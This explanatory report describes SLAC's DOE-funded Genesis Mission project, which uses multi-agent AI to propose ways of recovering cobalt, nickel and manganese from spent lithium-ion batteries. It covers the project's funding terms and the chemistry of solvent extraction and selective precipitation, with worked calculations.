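# SLAC's Genesis Mission project on multi-agent AI for recovering metals from spent lithium-ion batteries

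## What is the SLAC project, and what has it promised?

SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory, which Stanford University operates for the US Department of Energy (DOE), is leading a nine-month research project with the University of Southern California (USC) on using AI to recycle lithium-ion batteries. The team plans to have several AI programs, each with its own role, propose chemical routes for separating cobalt, nickel and manganese from worn-out batteries. Researchers will test some of those routes in the lab and feed the results back to the programs to improve the next proposals. SLAC announced the project on 22 July 2026, the day the DOE made its selection public (Anderson, 2026, *SLAC to lead Genesis Mission AI project to recover critical metals*).

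The Genesis Mission, a programme led by the Department of Energy (DOE) that began with an executive order, is to fund SLAC's battery project. The programme aims to combine AI systems, data and research facilities in one platform and double the productivity of US research within a decade, according to Savannah River National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission*. SLAC's project is one of 278 that the DOE chose in July, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026).

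The project's title, as Anderson gives it, describes "A Multi-agent AI Framework for Discovering Chemical Drivers" that govern "Selective Critical Metal Recovery from Complex Battery Waste". Recovery is "selective" when a process step extracts one metal and leaves the others behind. The "chemical drivers" are presumably the factors that determine which metal is extracted, such as the acidity of a solution or the shape of the molecule that binds the metal, though the team does not seem to have defined the phrase publicly. Spent batteries are "complex" waste because they contain many ingredients.

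### The stated goals

Almost all of the team's commitments come from one sentence by the lead researcher, Ahamed Irshad Maniyanganam, in Anderson's announcement. Over nine months, SLAC and USC will run "several AI-experiment cycles", "aiming to recover target metals at 80 percent ...". They will also benchmark the approach against conventional methods of literature search and metal recovery.

A cycle here means one round of AI proposals, laboratory tests and feedback, and "several" does not fix how many there will be. Purity is the share of the final product that is the metal the team wants. The team aims for 80 percent but does not guarantee it. Maniyanganam did not specify whether the 80 percent is a share of all the metals in the product or of the whole product, and the difficulty of the target depends heavily on which he meant. The announcement also set no figure for yield, the share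 of the metal in the starting material that ends up in the product. A process can reach high purity with a low yield if it collects a small, clean fraction and discards the rest.

The benchmark consists of two comparisons. The first compares the agents with a conventional literature search to test how well they find ideas. The second compares the resulting chemistry with existing recovery methods to test whether the ideas are any good. The agents could succeed at only the first, for instance by finding in a day a route that a chemist would have found in a month but that works no better than what recyclers already do.

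Some of the reasons given for the project have no matching goal. Anderson wrote that extraction now takes large amounts of chemicals, generates significant waste and involves extensive trial and error. The benchmark may be relevant to the trial and error, but the team has published no target for using less reagent or producing less waste. It has also published no target for the "discovering" in the title, so a process that reached 80 percent purity would meet the goal even if no one understood why it worked. AZoM reprinted the announcement under a stronger headline, *Multi-Agent AI Framework Targets High-Purity Recovery of Critical Transition Metals* (2026), though neither Anderson nor Maniyanganam used the phrase "high-purity".

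### The team

SLAC's share of the work belongs largely to the SLAC-Stanford Battery Center, a joint centre for research on energy storage. Its researchers use SLAC's X-ray facilities to watch the inside of cells as they charge, discharge and degrade, according to SLAC's *Securing our energy future* (2026). Maniyanganam is an associate scientist there, according to Stanford University's *Stanford and SLAC to lead Genesis Mission projects*. GovCIO Media & Research's *What Battery Recycling Could Tell Us About AI's Role in Experimentation* quotes Maniyanganam as saying "I'm an electrochemistry and battery material scientist who knows the battery problem", and adding that an unnamed collaborator is the one who is good at AI and theoretical modelling.

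Frank Abild-Pedersen fits at least the modelling half of that description. He co-directs SUNCAT, a SLAC-Stanford centre for catalysis, and works on the theory and computer simulation of reactions at solid surfaces. According to SLAC's *Frank Abild-Pedersen*, his early research derived energy correlations, regular relationships between the energies of different reaction steps. Chemists use them to screen many candidate catalysts quickly, because they can calculate a few numbers for each one instead of studying it in full. A search for the "chemical drivers" of metal separation sounds similar, though the team has not described it that way.

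Jagjit Nanda is the Battery Center's executive director. Stanford University's page on him lists work on materials for lithium batteries and for alternatives built on sodium, zinc, iron and manganese, and on imaging and spectroscopy using neutrons, X-rays and laser light.

The fourth investigator, Jayakanth Ravichandran, leads USC's part. He is a professor of chemical engineering and materials science and of electrical and computer engineering. *Multiple USC-led projects receive U.S. Department of Energy Genesis Mission awards* (Raffio, 2026) lists USC as a "subawardee", meaning that its funding comes through SLAC's award. A 2017 profile in Power Systems Design, *Novel materials bid to create new energy sources*, describes Ravichandran's work as designing new materials from transition metals, which include cobalt, nickel and manganese.

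Judging by their credentials, the four know a great deal about battery materials and surface reactions. Neither Abild-Pedersen's profile nor Nanda's lists the industrial separation of metals as a research interest. This may be part of the appeal of agents that can search other fields, and the team may also need advice from people who have run a recycling line.

### From a spent battery to a solution of metals

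A lithium-ion cell stores and releases energy by moving lithium ions between a positive electrode, the cathode, and a negative electrode, the anode, which is usually graphite. A thin porous separator keeps the electrodes from touching, and the ions travel through a liquid electrolyte, a lithium salt in an organic solvent. Manufacturers mix powdered cathode material with a little polymer glue and coat it onto aluminium foil, and they coat the graphite onto copper foil. An electric car's battery pack holds from about a hundred to several thousand cells, plus casing, wiring and cooling.

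Any cobalt, nickel or manganese in a lithium-ion battery is in the cathode powder. Two families of cathode dominate in electric cars. NMC cathodes are oxides of lithium, nickel, manganese and cobalt, and the digits after the name give the atomic ratio of the last three: equal parts in NMC111, 6:2:2 in NMC622 and 8:1:1 in NMC811. LFP cathodes contain lithium, iron and phosphate, but no nickel, manganese or cobalt. Based on the chemical formulas, cobalt makes up about 20 percent of the mass of NMC111 powder but only 6 percent of NMC811, while nickel rises from about 20 percent to 48. Anderson writes that a single spent car battery holds "tens of pounds" of such metals, but this can only be true of a pack with a nickel-based cathode, because an LFP pack has none of the metals the project names.

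According to a Stanford University article in Lab Manager, recyclers have two main sources of material: defective scrap from battery factories and dead batteries. Factory scrap is easier to handle because the recycler can know exactly what is in it. The SLAC team has chosen to work with dead batteries.

Recyclers commonly discharge the packs first, to reduce the risk of fire, and then shred them. Sieves, magnets and air currents remove most of the steel, copper, aluminium and plastic. This leaves black mass, a dark powder of cathode material and graphite with scraps of foil and traces of electrolyte. If a plant shreds NMC and LFP cells together, the powder also contains iron and phosphate.

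To get at the metals, the recycler dissolves the black mass, usually in sulphuric acid with some hydrogen peroxide. The acid alone does the job poorly. Much of the metal in an NMC cathode is in a highly charged form that does not dissolve easily, and the peroxide supplies electrons that bring it down to a form that does. If M stands for the mixture of nickel, manganese and cobalt, the overall reaction is roughly:

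2 LiMO₂ + 3 H₂SO₄ + H₂O₂ → 2 MSO₄ + Li₂SO₄ + 4 H₂O + O₂

A filter removes the graphite, which does not dissolve. The liquid that passes through, called the leachate, is an acidic solution containing lithium, nickel, cobalt and manganese, often with copper, aluminium and iron from the foils and casings.

Separating metals such as nickel and cobalt from one another, efficiently and at high purity, is harder than getting them out of the battery, according to GovCIO Media & Research. The project's research question probably starts with this separation problem. The article names one method, solvent extraction, in which the operator shakes the leachate with an oily liquid that binds some metals more strongly than others, then separates the two layers. Another method is selective precipitation, in which a reagent turns one dissolved metal into a solid and leaves the rest in solution.

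The United States lists cobalt, nickel and manganese as critical minerals, meaning it considers them essential to its economy or security and at risk of supply disruption. The term covers refined metals as well as ores. Securing the supply of critical minerals is one of the national challenges the DOE set for the Genesis Mission. Anderson's argument for the project is that metal from old batteries could replace some of what the country now imports.

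### Language models and agents

The AI in the project's title is most likely a set of language models, although the team has not confirmed this. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, so that it can answer questions, summarise papers and write computer code.

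A language model on its own only produces text. An AI agent is a language model with a role, tools and the ability to take several steps towards a goal. The model writes a request, such as a search of a chemistry database. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the model writes its next request. This continues until the task is finished or someone stops it. In a multi-agent framework, several agents with different roles pass work to one another. GovCIO Media & Research reported that some of SLAC's agents will search the scientific literature and other data, including the DOE's American Science Cloud, and some will develop hypotheses.

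The team hopes that agents will read more widely than a battery chemist has time to. Anderson mentions fields "ranging from biochemistry to geology". Both are relevant to metal recovery, because biochemists study proteins that bind one metal in preference to another, and geologists study how metals separate as ores form. Neither SLAC nor USC has yet given an example of a separation route found through such a search.

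Researchers will choose which of the proposed experiments to run, carry them out in the laboratory and report back to the agents. This makes the project more cautious than the Genesis Mission, the programme paying for it. *Agents and the Genesis Mission*, a set of draft slides with a contact address at Argonne National Laboratory, gives the programme's goal as "autonomous, high-throughput, continuously operating scientific systems".

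### What is not public

The announcements since July have added little about the design. A USC department notice, USC's *Professors Zhenglu Li and Jayakanth Ravichandran Selected for DOE Genesis Mission* (2026), offers congratulations and no technical detail. SLAC's director, John Sarrao, mentioned the project in an interview that GovCIO Media & Research's *This National Lab is Using Multi-Agent AI to Accelerate Scientific Discovery* summarises, again without detail. In October SLAC (2026) announced that it would lead another Genesis project that connects AI reasoning directly with experiments, but that one concerns catalysis and should not be confused with the battery work. As of early December 2026, these matters remain open:

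- How much money the project will get. The Department of Energy (2026) listed Maniyanganam, the title and the laboratory without an amount. The DOE's call for proposals, which Electric Energy Online (2026) reprinted, set a range of $500,000 to $750,000 for nine-month awards. Selection only opened negotiations and did not commit the DOE to pay.
- Which AI models the agents run on. The Department of Energy offered the selected teams agent frameworks and models from industry partners, but named none of them, and SLAC has not said whether it will use them.
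- How many agents there are. Anderson wrote "multiple".
- What the team will feed into the process. It could be black mass from a commercial recycler, cells that the researchers take apart themselves, or a clean solution mixed in the laboratory to imitate leachate. The cathode type is also unknown, and so is the full list of target metals: Anderson introduced cobalt, nickel and manganese with "such as", and no account of the project names lithium as a target.
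- Which chemistry the team will try first. Solvent extraction is the only method that GovCIO Media & Research names, and it appears there as "one approach".
- Any results. Neither SLAC nor USC appears to have announced a recovered metal, a purity figure or a completed cycle.

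## How does the Genesis Mission fund and judge the project?

Under the competition's rules, SLAC's team can receive at most $750,000 and has nine months to spend it. Partway through, reviewers decide whether the team may compete for a much larger grant. Their decision is meant to depend on whether AI improved the research, rather than on how pure the recovered metal is.

### From an executive order to 278 projects

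President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 with Executive Order 14363. Only Congress can appropriate money, so the Department of Energy (DOE) has drawn on a July 2025 tax and spending law and its other appropriations. In December, the DOE announced over $320 million in awards to begin building a shared computing platform for the programme, according to its *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025).

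SLAC's project came out of the next step, an open competition. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2026), a request for applications released on 17 March 2026, sets out the terms and about $294 million in funding. Teams could apply under 21 topics, including nuclear fusion, microelectronics and, as topic 3, the supply of critical minerals. The department received more than 5,000 applications, according to UT Austin's *Department of Energy’s New AI-for-Science ‘Genesis Mission’ Awards Funding*. It selected 278 in July, at most about 6 percent of them.

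Universities lead 168 of the 278 projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. The Department of Energy counted 157 companies among the 342 participating institutions, so most are partners rather than leaders. SLAC has not announced a company on its team, and lacking one would be a problem if the team tried to advance.

The July awards probably total at most about $268 million. AAU, an association of research universities, quotes the magazine Science as reporting that all but one of the winners will get the small nine-month awards. The exception is presumably the $60 million nuclear energy project that the DOE called its largest, and the estimate assumes that the other 277 teams each receive the maximum. Gowder (2026), writing for SSTI, a nonprofit that follows US science and innovation policy, described the awards as "totaling up to $5 billion". This looks like a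 mix-up, because AAU reports that the White House gave more than $5 billion as the total of all Genesis Mission commitments.

SLAC's award could also fall through. The DOE may cancel negotiations with a selected team for any reason until it issues the money, and SLAC does not appear to have announced that its negotiations are complete.

For most awards, the DOE planned to use a flexible kind of contract that either pays when a team reaches set milestones or reimburses its costs. SLAC, as a national laboratory, already works for the DOE under a standing contract, and under the request for applications the department would fund it directly through that contract. The 80 percent purity target is therefore probably not a condition of payment. USC would receive its share from SLAC. The DOE encouraged this arrangement in April, when it asked each team to send one application from a lead institution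 with the others as subawardees.

### Which part of the call the project answers

Each small-team application had to address one "focus area" within a topic. SLAC's project most closely matches area 3-F, "Connections for Isolation", in which the Department of Energy asked for AI models that "identify chemical drivers that significantly improve the separation of CMMs from heterogeneous mixtures" (CMMs are critical minerals and materials). Applicants were to draw on knowledge at many scales, from the quantum behaviour of molecules to the properties of bulk materials.

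The project's title follows this wording closely. "Chemical drivers" appears in both, "selective critical metal recovery" is a kind of separation of critical minerals, and "complex battery waste" is a heterogeneous mixture. The match to 3-F is an inference, because SLAC's announcement does not name a focus area. The main alternative is 3-D, "Extraction and Processing Technologies", which covers the refining and recycling of critical minerals, whereas 3-F does not mention recycling by name. The project probably did not enter under the area for biological methods, because it is not among the critical-minerals projects in a Department of Energy brochure on its biology programme's selections.

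The area SLAC applied under affects what would count as good work. Area 3-F belongs to the DOE's Basic Energy Sciences programme, which funds fundamental research, and it calls for research into the causes of better separation. Area 3-D belongs to two offices concerned with mining, materials and manufacturing, and its stated aim is a complete domestic supply chain. If SLAC applied under 3-F, the purity target would measure the less important part of the requested work, because the team could meet it without knowing why its method worked.

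### The terms of the two phases

The Genesis Mission makes awards of two sizes, Phase I and Phase II. SLAC has a Phase I award, which funds a short trial of whether an idea deserves a Phase II award. The terms below come from the request for applications and the 27 April version of the Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026).

| | Phase I | Phase II |
|---|---|---|
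| Total award | $500,000 to $750,000 | About $6 million to $15 million |
| Length | Nine months | Three years |
| Purpose | Demonstrate a research workflow that uses AI and measure whether it helps | Pursue the promising directions |
| Required partners | At least two of three kinds: national laboratories or scientific user facilities; companies; universities, nonprofits and others | At least one laboratory or user facility and at least one company |

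SLAC and USC meet the Phase I partner rule as a laboratory and a university. The budget must cover total costs, including each institution's overheads, so two research groups will share a fairly modest sum.

In April the Department of Energy told applicants to prepare budgets for 1 July 2026 to 31 March 2027. But it did not announce the selections until 22 July, and negotiations still had to follow, so SLAC's actual dates are probably later. The department holds a go/no-go review at least six months after each award starts to decide whether the team is eligible for Phase II. If SLAC's award had started on 22 July, the review could take place as early as 22 January 2027 and the nine-month award would end on 22 April. A later start would push both dates back.

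The DOE lets teams ask to postpone the review by up to three months to finish planned work, such as experiments. This could help a project that has to carry out chemistry between rounds of AI proposals. It would also move the decision to the end of the nine months, leaving no funded time between the decision and the end of Phase I.

Phase II applications from these teams are due on 17 December 2026. For SLAC, that is less than five months after selection and at least five weeks before its earliest possible review. The DOE described the Phase II proposal as part of the go/no-go process, so it may plan to consider the application and the later results together. Still, SLAC would have to apply with perhaps half of the project done.

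The Department of Energy (DOE) amended the request on 10, 17 and 20 April without changing the December date. The last amendment moved the Phase I deadline from 28 April to 1 May. The DOE's *Funding Opportunity Announcements (FOAs)* page lists the new May date alongside the old December one. In late August the federal grants website still listed 17 December as the competition's closing date and the 20 April amendment as the latest version. The competition stays open after the deadline, but the DOE may decline late applications without reviewing them.

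### What "AI advantage" asks a team to measure

The DOE wants Phase I teams to evaluate the potential for "AI advantage". In practice this means comparing research done with AI against some standard and putting a number on the difference. The Department of Energy listed several kinds of evidence that could count. Applied to battery recycling, they might look like this:

- **More predictive power or insight from well-prepared data.** The agents might predict which metals will stay in solution more accurately than existing models do.
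- **A tighter link between data and experiments.** Each laboratory result might confirm or rule out a specific hypothesis about why two metals separate.
- **Faster discovery.** The team might reach a useful separation route in fewer weeks or fewer experiments.
- **Scaling.** The team might show how much the proposals improve as the agents get more data or more computing power.
- **Better experimental workflows.** The AI might choose settings such as acidity or temperature, or researchers might automate some of the steps.

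Teams may also propose their own measures. The DOE's description of Phase I sets no minimum gain and no common baseline, so teams have a lot of freedom in choosing their comparisons. This makes sense for a programme that covers both particle physics and geothermal wells, but it also means that a team could choose a weak comparison and beat it easily. SLAC plans to benchmark its agents against conventional literature search, apparently to meet the Phase I requirement. Reaching its 80 percent purity target would not show that the agents helped, because a chemist working without them might reach 80 percent too.

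The DOE asked for a "quantitative assessment" of whether the approach is on course to become a "transformative scientific capability". A careful finding that the agents added little would meet the request for an assessment, but it would give the DOE little reason to pay for three more years. A team that hopes for Phase II therefore has an incentive to find an advantage, and independent checks on how it compares results with and without the agents would help.

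### The odds of a larger award

The DOE describes a Phase II project as three to five times the effort of a Phase I project per year, for three years. To turn this into dollars, it first converts the nine-month budgets into yearly ones:

- At the low end, $500,000 × 12/9 is about $667,000 a year. Three times that is $2 million a year, or $6 million over three years.
- At the high end, $750,000 × 12/9 is $1 million a year. Five times that is $5 million a year, or $15 million over three years.

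The Department of Energy printed this calculation without the multipliers of three and five, so the equations do not balance as written, but the totals are right. Without the words "per year", three to five times a Phase I award would be only $1.5 million to $3.75 million in total. The words were missing from most places in the original request, and the DOE added them throughout on 10 April, when it also said that budgets outside the range are acceptable where appropriate.

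The Department of Energy expects only a small fraction of Phase I teams to win a Phase II award, but it has not given a number. Even if only a tenth of the 277 July teams each won a separate Phase II award, the awards would cost the department between $170 million and $420 million over three years. Funding for 2027 depends on Congress, and as of April the department had not decided which focus areas to include that year, so a team could pass its review and find no money available for its subject. A Phase I project ends if it does not win a Phase II award.

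SLAC's team would have to add a company to advance to Phase II. A commercial recycler would be a natural choice because it could supply real battery waste and experience running a plant, but an AI company would also qualify. The company could take part without DOE money if it contributed ideas to the research. If it took DOE money, it would have to cover at least 20 percent of its own research costs.

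A Phase II application can combine several Phase I teams, drop some of their members and add new ones. The battery project could therefore also continue as one part of a larger separation project, possibly under a different leader.

Some teams have already reached Phase II without going through the Phase I trial, because applicants who believed they had met its goals could apply directly for the larger award in 2026. In October the DOE announced 12 such awards, worth $159 million in total, and six more Phase I projects (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). The Phase II awards average about $13 million, near the top of the expected range. One went to AXIS, a University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign project that will use AI to design more efficient electrochemical processes for extracting rare-earth elements. AXIS targets different metals,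 but its award shows that the DOE is willing to fund AI for chemical separation in Phase II. It could also make a second large award in the same field harder to justify.

### The shared platform

Winning teams get computing and AI resources as well as money. The DOE is building what it calls the American Science and Security Platform, and two of its main parts are already under way. The American Science Cloud is a system on which researchers share and analyse data, and the Transformational AI Models Consortium prepares scientific data and builds AI models from it. Awardees also get access to supercomputers at the national laboratories and partner facilities, along with the agent frameworks and commercial models already mentioned. Free computing could be worth a lot to a project with at most $750,000, although the DOE has not published how much computing each team will receive.

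In return, the Department of Energy expects teams to put their data, models and other products on the platform when practical, with descriptions that let other authorised users find and reuse them. SLAC's failed separations could be valuable there, because chemists rarely publish failed experiments and an AI system given only successes has little information about where a method fails. Since access is limited to authorised users, the public may still have to wait for a paper to see what the team did.

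### Related projects, and one that is easily confused with it

Other Phase I teams are working on similar separations by different means. At the University of California, Santa Barbara, Justin Wilson leads HARVEST-CMM, which will use AI to design proteins together with chelators, molecules that grip a metal ion at several points at once. The DOE's biology programme lists the project under area 3-G, "Biological Pathways". MIT has a Phase I project on separating rare earths electrochemically, using an electric current or voltage (MIT, 2026). HARVEST-CMM is the closer comparison for SLAC's work, since UC Santa Barbara gives nickel and cobalt as examples of metals that are hard to isolate from ores, recycled electronics and industrial waste. If the SLAC agents search as widely as the team hopes, they should find both approaches in the literature.

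SLAC won a second Genesis award as lead institution in October. Berkeley Lab lists it as "Closed-Loop Autonomous Discovery of Mechanistic Activity-Selectivity-Stability Rules in Catalysis", under the Genesis topic of autonomous laboratories. "Selectivity" here refers to how well a catalyst favours one chemical reaction over others, not to separating metals. SLAC says the project aims to understand and design catalytic processes for making energy and chemicals.

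## Why is it hard to separate cobalt, nickel and manganese?

Dissolved cobalt, nickel and manganese are all 2+ ions of similar size, so a reagent that captures one usually captures some of the others. Recyclers get clean metal out of old batteries by repeating the separation steps, but each repeat uses more acid and alkali and loses some metal.

### Dissolving the cathode

Leaching dissolves the black mass using acid and a reducing agent, usually hydrogen peroxide. In an NMC111 cathode, the nickel mostly has a charge of 2+, the cobalt 3+ and the manganese 4+. The peroxide reduces the cobalt and manganese to 2+ as well, which removes the clearest difference between the three metals.

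Leaching conditions vary between studies. Vieceli, Ottink and colleagues (2023), in *Solvent extraction of cobalt from spent lithium-ion batteries*, leached real black mass from mixed battery packs in hydrochloric acid and peroxide at 80 °C for two hours, with 100 grams of powder per litre. Mazur and Penha (2025), in *Fractional and simultaneous precipitation*, modelled their solution on electric-car waste leached in sulphuric acid and peroxide at 50 °C for one hour.

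*An applied machine learning framework for waste lithium-ion battery leaching* (Nogueira, Sosa and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaching tends to consume more chemicals than any other step, and that plants typically use more reagent than the reaction needs. The surplus acid stays in the leachate, and the recycler has to neutralise it later.

The leachates vary even more than the recipes. Mazur and Penha collected published compositions of leachates from NMC batteries and found cobalt concentrations from about 5 to 35 grams per litre and nickel concentrations from less than 0.1 to 41. They could not work out a representative average, so they copied a single leachate of their own. A separation that works on one of these solutions may need different settings for another.

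### Removing copper, iron and aluminium

Copper, iron and aluminium from the foils and casings come out first. They are easier to separate because their chemistry differs more from that of the target metals.

Vieceli and colleagues removed copper by cementation, which means adding a metal that gives up its electrons more readily than copper does. They used iron:

Cu²⁺ + Fe → Cu + Fe²⁺

The copper comes out as solid metal and iron takes its place in the solution. Iron is easier to remove than copper if the recycler first oxidises it from a charge of 2+ to 3+. Iron(2+) forms a solid hydroxide at almost the same pH as cobalt and nickel. (pH measures acidity. Lower numbers are more acidic, and each whole step is a tenfold change.) Iron(3+) forms its hydroxide in much more acidic solution, where the target metals should stay dissolved. Aluminium forms its hydroxide at a somewhat higher pH than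 iron(3+), and adding sodium hydroxide, a strong alkali, removes both.

Solvent extraction can also remove copper. In *Low-carbon footprint diluents in solvent extraction for lithium-ion battery recycling* (2023), Ahamed, Swoboda and colleagues extracted nearly all the copper at pH 1.5 with a commercial reagent, Acorga M5640, and found no significant loss of the other metals. They proposed precipitating the aluminium afterwards, at pH 4.6.

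### Why nickel and cobalt behave alike

Nickel and cobalt are neighbours in the periodic table. In water, an ion of either metal holds six water molecules around it, at the corners of an octahedron. In standard tables, the ionic radius is about 69 picometres for nickel, 75 for cobalt and 83 for manganese. An ion's attraction to a reagent depends largely on its charge and on how close the reagent can get, so most reagents bind nickel and cobalt with similar strength. The two metals can also replace each other in a crystal.

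Chemists therefore look for properties in which the metals differ more. Cobalt switches fairly readily from six neighbouring atoms to four, arranged as a tetrahedron, while nickel tends to keep six. The best reagents for separating the two use this difference in shape. Manganese is easier to oxidise than either and can come out of solution as solid manganese dioxide.

### How to measure a separation

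Yield, which many papers call recovery, measures how much of the target metal reaches the product, and purity measures how much of the product is that metal. A purity figure means little unless the chemist states what counts as the product. For example, ordinary cobalt sulphate crystals contain sulphate and water, so cobalt makes up only 21 percent of their mass even when it is 100 percent of the metal in them.

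In solvent extraction, the oily liquid contains an extractant, the molecule that binds the metal, dissolved in a diluent such as kerosene. After the oil and water are shaken together, some of each metal is in the oil and the rest is in the water. The IUPAC Gold Book defines the *distribution ratio*, D, as the total concentration of a substance in the extract, here the oil, divided by its total concentration in the other layer. A metal with a D of 10 is ten times as concentrated in the oil as in the water.

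The separation factor is the ratio of the D values of two metals under the same conditions. If cobalt has a D of 10 and nickel has a D of 0.1, their separation factor is 100.

The fraction of a metal that moves into the oil also depends on how much oil there is. If R is the volume of oil divided by the volume of water, the amount of metal in the oil is DR times the amount left in the water. The fraction extracted in one contact is therefore

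E = DR / (1 + DR)

A high separation factor does not guarantee a good result. D values of 1,000 for cobalt and 10 for nickel also give a separation factor of 100, but with equal volumes of oil and water, the oil would take 99.9 percent of the cobalt and 90.9 percent of the nickel. The chemist needs D values that are far apart and on either side of 1.

### A worked example

Suppose D is 10 for cobalt and 0.1 for nickel, the volumes of oil and water are equal (R = 1), and there is no manganese. One contact then extracts 10/11 (90.9 percent) of the cobalt and 0.1/1.1 (9.1 percent) of the nickel.

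If the feed contains one part each of cobalt and nickel, the oil extracts 0.909 parts of cobalt and 0.091 parts of nickel, so the extracted metal is 90.9 percent cobalt. If the feed contains eight parts nickel to one part cobalt, the ratio in NMC811, the oil still extracts 9.1 percent of the nickel, but that is now 0.727 parts, and the purity drops to 55.6 percent.

To improve it, the chemist can wash the metals out of the oil with acid, a step called stripping, then extract them again under the original conditions. The table tracks one part cobalt and eight parts nickel through repeated extractions. The purity figures are based only on cobalt and nickel atoms.

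| Extractions | Cobalt in product | Nickel in product | Cobalt purity | Cobalt yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (feed) | 1.000 | 8.000 | 11.1% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.727 | 55.6% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 0.826 | 0.066 | 92.6% | 82.6% |
| 3 | 0.751 | 0.006 | 99.2% | 75.1% |

Each extraction removes most of the remaining nickel and leaves behind about a tenth of the remaining cobalt. A plant can recover much of that cobalt by processing the leftover solution again, but this requires more equipment and a larger stock of oil.

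Plants often use counter-current stages, in which the oil and water flow in opposite directions through a row of tanks. Vieceli and colleagues used the Kremser equation to estimate how many stages a process needs. For a metal with P = DR, it gives the fraction left unextracted after n stages as (P − 1)/(Pⁿ⁺¹ − 1). Adding more of these extraction stages recovers more cobalt but does not make it purer. In the example above, two counter-current stages raise the cobalt yield from 90.9 to 99.1 percent, but the nickel extracted also rises, from 9.1 to 9.9 percent, and the purity stays at 55.6 percent.

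The operator can remove impurities from the loaded oil by scrubbing it, which means washing it with a solution that contains the target metal. This metal displaces the impurities into the water. When Vieceli and colleagues extracted manganese, the oil also took up 18 percent of the cobalt and 13 percent of the nickel, and scrubbing with a manganese solution removed both.

### Real extractants and the role of pH

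The main extractants for battery metals are weak acids. Two molecules of extractant, written HA, each give up a hydrogen ion and bind one metal ion between them:

M²⁺ + 2 HA → MA₂ + 2 H⁺

This reaction explains why pH matters. An acidic solution contains many hydrogen ions, which push the reaction to the left and keep the metal in the water. Adding alkali removes hydrogen ions and lets the metal move into the oil. Stripping uses strong acid to reverse the reaction.

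Chemists describe an extractant by its half-extraction pH, the pH at which half of a metal moves into the oil. From the equation that Ahamed and colleagues fitted to their measurements, it follows that for these metals, with equal volumes of oil and water,

D = 10^(2 × (pH − half-extraction pH))

Raising the pH by one unit should therefore multiply D by 100. The gap between two metals' half-extraction pH values sets their separation factor. A gap of 1 gives the factor of 100 in the worked example. Ahamed and colleagues' rule of thumb for a good separation is a gap of 1.5, which corresponds to a factor of about 1,000.

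By this measure, the choice of extractant makes a large difference. DEHPA, a phosphoric acid with oily side chains, separates manganese from cobalt well but is poor at separating cobalt from nickel. Ahamed and colleagues cite an earlier measurement that found a gap of only 0.26 between cobalt and nickel at 25 °C, which gives a separation factor of about 3. For Cyanex 272, a related phosphinic acid, they cite values of 5.3 for cobalt and 7.0 for nickel. That gap of 1.7 gives a factor of about 2,500. According to Vieceli and colleagues, phosphinic acids such as Cyanex 272 do better because they stabilise the four-neighbour arrangement that cobalt forms in the oil. They also cite a review that found 13 plants using Cyanex 272 by 2005, together making about half of the Western world's cobalt.

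Real solutions follow the formula only roughly. Vieceli and colleagues tested Cyanex 272 on their battery solution after removing nearly all the manganese. The table shows their runs with equal volumes of oil and water and 0.6 moles of extractant per litre. The separation factors and purities are calculated from the concentrations they measured. Purity is by mass, based only on cobalt and nickel.

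| pH | Cobalt extracted | Nickel extracted | Separation factor | Cobalt purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 43% | 4% | 16 | 97.6% |
| 5 (four runs) | 92–93% | 2–15% | 80–550 | 96.4–99.5% |
| 6 | nearly 100% | 18% | 1,400 | 96.0% |

The run with the highest separation factor gave the least pure cobalt, because at pH 6 the oil had already taken up almost all the cobalt and could only gain nickel. The purities are also higher than a nickel-rich feed would give, since this feed held over four times as much cobalt as nickel. With a feed of eight parts nickel to one part cobalt, a typical run at pH 5 would give cobalt about 61 percent pure, close to the 55.6 percent in the worked example.

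The four runs at pH 5 used the same settings, yet the nickel extracted ranged from 2 to 15 percent. The team calculated this small amount by subtracting the nickel left in the water from the nickel in the feed, so a slight error in either number changes the result a lot. A chemist who ran the experiment only once could easily believe a new setting had helped when it had no effect.

In *Phase Behavior of Saponified Cyanex 272 and Counter-Current Extraction of Co(II)*, Locati, Barnwal and colleagues (2026) used the same extractant on a solution from spent NMC9.5.5 batteries, whose cathodes contain about 18 nickel atoms for each cobalt atom. A single contact at pH 5.5 extracted about 95 percent of the cobalt, and a simulated counter-current process extracted over 99 percent. With this much nickel, high purity is harder to achieve than high yield, because extracting just 5 percent of the nickel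 would bring almost as much nickel as cobalt into the oil.

A full process uses several extractions in sequence. After removing copper and aluminium, Ahamed and colleagues would extract manganese with DEHPA at pH 4.6, cobalt with Cyanex 272 at pH 4.8 and nickel with more Cyanex 272 at pH 6.3. Sodium carbonate would then turn the remaining lithium into solid lithium carbonate. The pH for manganese looks too high, because the same researchers report that DEHPA already extracts half the nickel at pH 4.2 to 4.4 in the diluent they chose for this step. Vieceli and colleagues extracted 96 percent of the manganese at pH 2.3.

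### Selective precipitation

Precipitation needs no oil, which makes it simpler and cheaper. The recycler adds alkali, and each metal in turn should reach a pH at which it forms a solid hydroxide. The solubility product of the hydroxide, Ksp, predicts when this happens. For a metal with a charge of 2+, the solid begins to form when

[M²⁺] × [OH⁻]² = Ksp

where the brackets mean concentrations in moles per litre. WebAssign's *Selected Solubility Product Constants* gives 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ for cobalt hydroxide. If the solution contains 0.1 moles of cobalt per litre, close to the concentration in Mazur and Penha's leachate, the calculation runs as follows:

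- [OH⁻]² = 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ / 0.1 = 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴
- [OH⁻] = 1.3 × 10⁻⁷
- pH = 14 + log₁₀(1.3 × 10⁻⁷) = 7.1

The table repeats this calculation for the other metals, each at 0.1 moles per litre and 25 °C. For iron(III) and aluminium ions, which have a charge of 3+, the formula uses the cube of [OH⁻]. The nickel value comes from eCampusOntario's *Appendix K* and the rest from WebAssign.

| Hydroxide | Solubility product | Begins to form at pH |
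|---|---|---|
| Iron(III) | 2.5 × 10⁻³⁹ | 1.5 |
| Aluminium | 1.9 × 10⁻³³ | 3.4 |
| Copper | 2.2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 4.7 |
| Nickel | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 |
| Iron(II) | 8.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 7.0 |
| Cobalt | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 7.1 |
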